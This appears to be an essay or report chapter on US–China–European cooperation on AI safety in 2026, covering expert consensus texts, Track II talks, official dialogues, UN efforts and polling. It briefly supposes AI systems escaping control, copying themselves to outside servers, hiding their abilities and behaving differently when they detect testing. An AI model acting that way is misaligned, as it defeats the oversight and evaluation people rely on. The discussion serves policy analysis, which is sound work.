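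*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. They came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and from public bodies including the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. All took part as individuals, so the result does not bind their employers.

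The central idea is that rivals have "areas of mutual interest", where they lose little by sharing. Casper and Mindermann compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share safety information because a crash makes people afraid of flying in general. A test of whether a model can help someone make a virus is a good candidate for sharing, because keeping it secret would not help a company sell anything. A method for making models follow instructions more reliably is a worse candidate, because it also improves the product.

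The writers circulated a draft and revised it several times after participants commented. They did not hold a vote, so there is no way to tell how many contributors supported each priority or how strongly. They also left out policy, so nobody had to agree on who should pay for the research or which companies should stop if it went badly.

Even so, the list covers most of the harms that worry the public. For child safety, the contributors judged the science fairly mature and saw getting companies to adopt it as the main problem. They wanted standards for watermarks and other labels that identify AI-generated images. For loss of control, they asked for tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested.

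Models that anyone can download are a harder subject. China's government has called for sharing AI as open source, and Chinese companies publish many such models. The contributors warned that users can easily remove the safeguards and that nobody can recall a model once it is released. They recommended testing these models for the worst misuse before release and filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which would reduce the risk while letting companies keep publishing them.

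### Agreeing on what the words mean

Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, have held Track II talks (meetings of experts without a government mandate) on AI and international security since October 2019. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) count 14 rounds of talks, and three research reports on terminology alone.

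The London statement shows why this work on vocabulary is necessary. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the English text beside the official Chinese translation. In the English, "non-state actors" include individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities" that intend and are able to misuse AI, while the Chinese calls them actors not authorised by a government (未经政府授权的行为者).

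If a government hired a private company to hack a foreign power grid, the English definition would cover the company because it is a non-governmental entity, but the Chinese definition would not because the company has a government's authorisation. Two countries could therefore sign this statement in good faith and later disagree about whether an attack had broken their agreement. The stakes also differ, with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English version and hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese version.

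Xiao Qian, a deputy director of the Tsinghua centre that holds the talks, describes them first-hand in Xiao (2026), *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*. They have covered definitions, loss of control, cyberattacks, biological risks and measures to build confidence. Xiao's impression is that many experts on both sides have similar concerns whatever their politics, but Xiao wants the talks to succeed, and people who consider cooperation pointless seldom spend years in such meetings.

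Xiao points out that as AI systems become more autonomous, a government may find it harder to tell a malfunction from a deliberate attack. If an American company's AI agent escaped and damaged a Chinese hospital network, officials in Beijing might have only hours to decide whether the US government had ordered the attack.

Official talks have covered some of the same themes as the unofficial ones, though nobody can show that the unofficial talks led to them. The American and Chinese governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. Sun Chenghao, another Tsinghua researcher, suggests inviting Britain, France and Russia to adopt the same principle. Sun also considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic, so the countries would have to agree on which uses are acceptable.

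Wasil and Durgin looked for agreement by collecting public statements from Chinese and American experts and policymakers. They found warnings from both countries about intelligence explosions and about systems that escape human control. For example, in a 2024 document, the Chinese standards committee TC260 told companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people, copy themselves or modify themselves. In the same document, it told companies to suspend users who enter illegal or "unhealthy" information three times in a row or five times in a day.

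Some of this agreement was inevitable, because Wasil and Durgin searched for statements that acknowledge extreme risks and left out arguments about whether the risks are real. They say their collection is neither systematic nor comprehensive. It shows that influential people in both countries have these worries, but not how many do.

American and Chinese proposals both called for international cooperation, but with different partners. An American bill proposed working on AI standards with "like-minded countries", which could exclude China. China's government wanted an institution under the United Nations, where the United States would have one vote among many, and insisted that no country should be left behind.

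### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The US and Chinese governments moved closer on AI in 2026, although Donald Trump and Xi disagree about much else. At a meeting in Beijing in May, they agreed to start a new official dialogue on AI. The first session took place in September as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then visited Washington, where both sides agreed to hold another round in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

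The United States and China use different names for the subject of their talks. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" suggests something fake, and the White House said that Xi had agreed to the term. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and it still calls the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The difference may be harmless, but an agreement limited to superintelligence in the usual sense would cover none of today's models.

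The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, has said the talks might cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. These are largely the priorities of the London statement. In November he added that the two countries expected to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgement in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet.

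Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions (quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The next day Trump said that he and Xi would create joint safety mechanisms, but he gave no details (reported in *Trump i Xi porozumieli się w sprawie AI* by the Polish broadcaster TVN24).

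None of this slows AI development. In September Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open its technology to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The disputes over chips and export controls continue. The two governments can agree to telephone each other after an accident much more easily than they can agree to prevent one, because neither has to give anything up in advance.

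Europe is not part of these talks, although an AI system that escaped from an American or Chinese laboratory could do as much damage in Europe as anywhere else.

### The United Nations and two rival clubs

European governments have more influence at the United Nations. In July 2026 all 193 member states met in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the EU's representative asked for an independent scientific basis for policy and warned against a race to the bottom, while the American adviser emphasised adoption and economic growth.

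A new UN scientific panel of 40 experts, which Bengio chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report there. The chairs left out policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

Before the meeting, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This division differs from the one between East and West. For a country with few computers and AI engineers, missing out on AI may be a more immediate danger than losing control of it.

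China has used this demand to recruit partners. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. According to DW, they included Russia, Belarus, Serbia and Brazil, along with 12 Asian and 10 African countries. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group that secures supplies of chips and minerals. The EU, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands joined it in June. Neither group is mainly about safety, and some participants in a Brookings discussion feared that the two would divide the world further.

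The G7, a group of rich democracies that includes the United States, Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Britain, reached a narrower agreement in June. Its leaders called for chatbots that adapt to users' ages and for joint measures against AI-generated images of child abuse. China is not a member, but its rules on AI companions for minors, which took effect a month later, are stricter.

### Where support exists and where nobody has asked

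The next table lists five kinds of joint work and the evidence of support for each. "Worried" means polls found concern about the harm, which is a weaker finding than support for working on it with other countries. "Empty" means the polls did not cover the subject.

| Joint work | Researchers in all three regions | Public: China | Public: Europe | Public: North America | Government: China | Governments: Europe | Governments: North America |
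|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | IDAIS, Singapore | Empty | Worried | Worried | Bletchley | Bletchley | Bletchley |
| Biological and cyber misuse | IDAIS, Singapore | Some worry | Worried | Worried | Bletchley, 2026 talks | Bletchley | Bletchley, 2026 talks |
| Protection of children | Singapore | Empty | Worried | Worried | National rules | G7 | G7 |
| Labelling of AI content | Singapore | Empty | Empty | Empty | National rules | EU law, G7 | G7 |
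| Incident reporting | IDAIS, Singapore | Empty | Empty | Empty | 2026 channel | EU law | 2026 channel (US only) |

The column for researchers is full largely because the same people signed several texts. Yao, Bengio, Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin started the International Dialogues and also sat on the steering committee in Singapore.

The column for the Chinese public has only one entry, which rests on the Melbourne survey because that survey included cybersecurity in its list of harms. The small surveys about extinction do not fill the first cell because they did not ask people what anyone should do about it.

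Some government entries are also weaker than they look. Joe Biden's administration signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and Trump's may not feel bound by it. The G7's support for labels comes from a code of conduct for AI developers from the same year. China and the EU have binding rules on labelling, so they may have more to discuss with each other about it than either has with the US.

### Relying on expert agreement

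Governments could adopt the definitions and tests in texts that scientists have already written instead of negotiating new ones. Chinese scientists also have some access to their country's leaders. Participants in the Beijing dialogue presented the red lines to senior officials. Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025 and publicly warned three months later about losing control of AI that improves itself, according to the aisafetychina newsletter's *Special Edition*.

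The best objection is that governments may use the same words with different aims. DigiChina doubts that Xi means the same by "loss of control" as the international AI safety community does. An essay published in the party's main theory journal the day before his July speech suggests a wider idea of human control that includes preserving people's judgement and power. A Chinese official could use "loss of control" to justify censoring chatbots, and an American official could use "safety" to justify keeping chips from China.

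People with different aims can agree on the same test. An American official might fear extinction, while a Chinese official might fear a model that spreads banned political ideas and cannot be deleted. Both need to know whether a model can copy itself to outside computers, and an experiment will give them the same answer. Shared tests work for abilities that engineers can measure, but not for a term such as "harmful content", for which the two officials would write different tests.

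Another problem is that some people in China see talk of extinction as a strategic move. Dong (2025) argues in *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* that countries now compete to define the dangers of AI. On this view, American warnings about existential risk from frontier models draw attention to Silicon Valley's products and make its companies look like indispensable partners in controlling them. A treaty built on those warnings would let the leading companies decide what counts as dangerous.

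Dong applies the same analysis to Europe's "trustworthy AI" and to China's slogan that AI safety is a global public good, but does not conclude that the risks are invented or that cooperation is hopeless. Western and Chinese scientists had jointly signed a statement with the Chinese slogan in Venice a year earlier, so a phrase can serve one country's interests and still be acceptable to others.

Scientists can also avoid much of the suspicion by describing events, such as a model copying itself or an attack on a water supply, without mentioning human extinction. The London statement mostly does this. But officials may then prepare for criminals who use AI and neglect systems that act on their own.

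### Building public demand first

Expert statements have no effect if political leaders ignore them, so campaigners might try to persuade voters first. Americans are more open to limits on AI than Trump's talk of winning suggests. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in June, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all.

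The answers vary greatly by age and party:

| Group | Leading in AI is extremely or very important (%) |
|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 26 |
| Ages 65 and over | 56 |
| Republicans and those leaning Republican | 54 |
| Democrats and those leaning Democratic | 34 |
| Men | 50 |
| Women | 36 |

Most Americans want their country to lead in AI, but fewer than half feel strongly about it. More think China is ahead (36%) than think the United States is (12%), although Trump claims an American lead of at least a year. People who think China is ahead might welcome limits that also bind China, or reject them because they would make it harder to catch up. Pew's published figures do not show which view is more common.

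Voters can pressure only their own governments, which limits this strategy. If Americans and Europeans won a slowdown but China kept developing AI, the danger would come from China instead. A campaign for a Western slowdown alone could also fail in the United States, because few Americans trust China to regulate AI.

Campaigners can answer that they want verifiable limits on both countries. Support in China may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because Xi has already called publicly for measures against loss of control, while the US lacks a president willing to accept limits. If so, American opinion matters more than Chinese opinion. Most of the Beijing students also rejected the idea that AI will be developed safely without cooperation between the two countries, which is slight further encouragement.

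A stronger reason for doubt is that turning a general preference for a pause into votes could take several elections. About half of Americans chose a pause over continued AI development in September 2026, but few voters name AI among their most important issues.

### Starting with shared harms

Governments could instead begin with harms that officials in all three regions already want to prevent, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and harm to children. They would not have to agree on how likely extinction is. In China, though, the evidence of public concern covers only cyberattacks. Some of the work also makes sense only if countries do it together. For example, the London signatories want every company that makes DNA to order to check whether a customer has requested part of a dangerous pathogen. If only American and European companies checked, an attacker could order elsewhere.

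The most serious objection, which Trippenbach and colleagues raised about age limits, is that governments might go no further. Leaders could sign child safety agreements every year and report steady progress while the risk of losing control of AI kept growing.

Cyberattacks pose another difficulty because governments also carry them out. An American agency that tells Beijing about a newly found software flaw may lose a way into Chinese networks. Biology is probably an easier place to start because both countries belong to the treaty banning biological weapons, though the London signatories consider cyberattacks more urgent.

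The way to avoid stopping too early is to choose measures that also help against loss of control. Testing a model before release can show whether it would help a terrorist make a virus, and the same laboratory can check whether the model hides its abilities. Rules on who may use the most capable models make theft and misuse harder, and leave fewer copies to find if a model becomes dangerous. Watermarks and age checks may be worthwhile for other reasons, but they don't help against loss of control.

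This makes shared harms the best starting point of the three. Work on them requires the experts' tests but not a common view of the future, and it can start without waiting for voters. Public pressure would still help later, when a test shows that a profitable model is unsafe and a government has to decide whether to delay it.

Incident reporting is the most promising example, because the United States and China have already agreed to it in principle. Much will depend on how they define an incident. If the definition covers only events that cause damage, a company whose model copied itself to an outside server and did nothing further would have no reason to report it. Yet that would be the most valuable warning, and one the company would be tempted to hide. American states have faced the same problem on a smaller scale, and Tanner and colleagues report that New York and California have coordinated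 on a definition.
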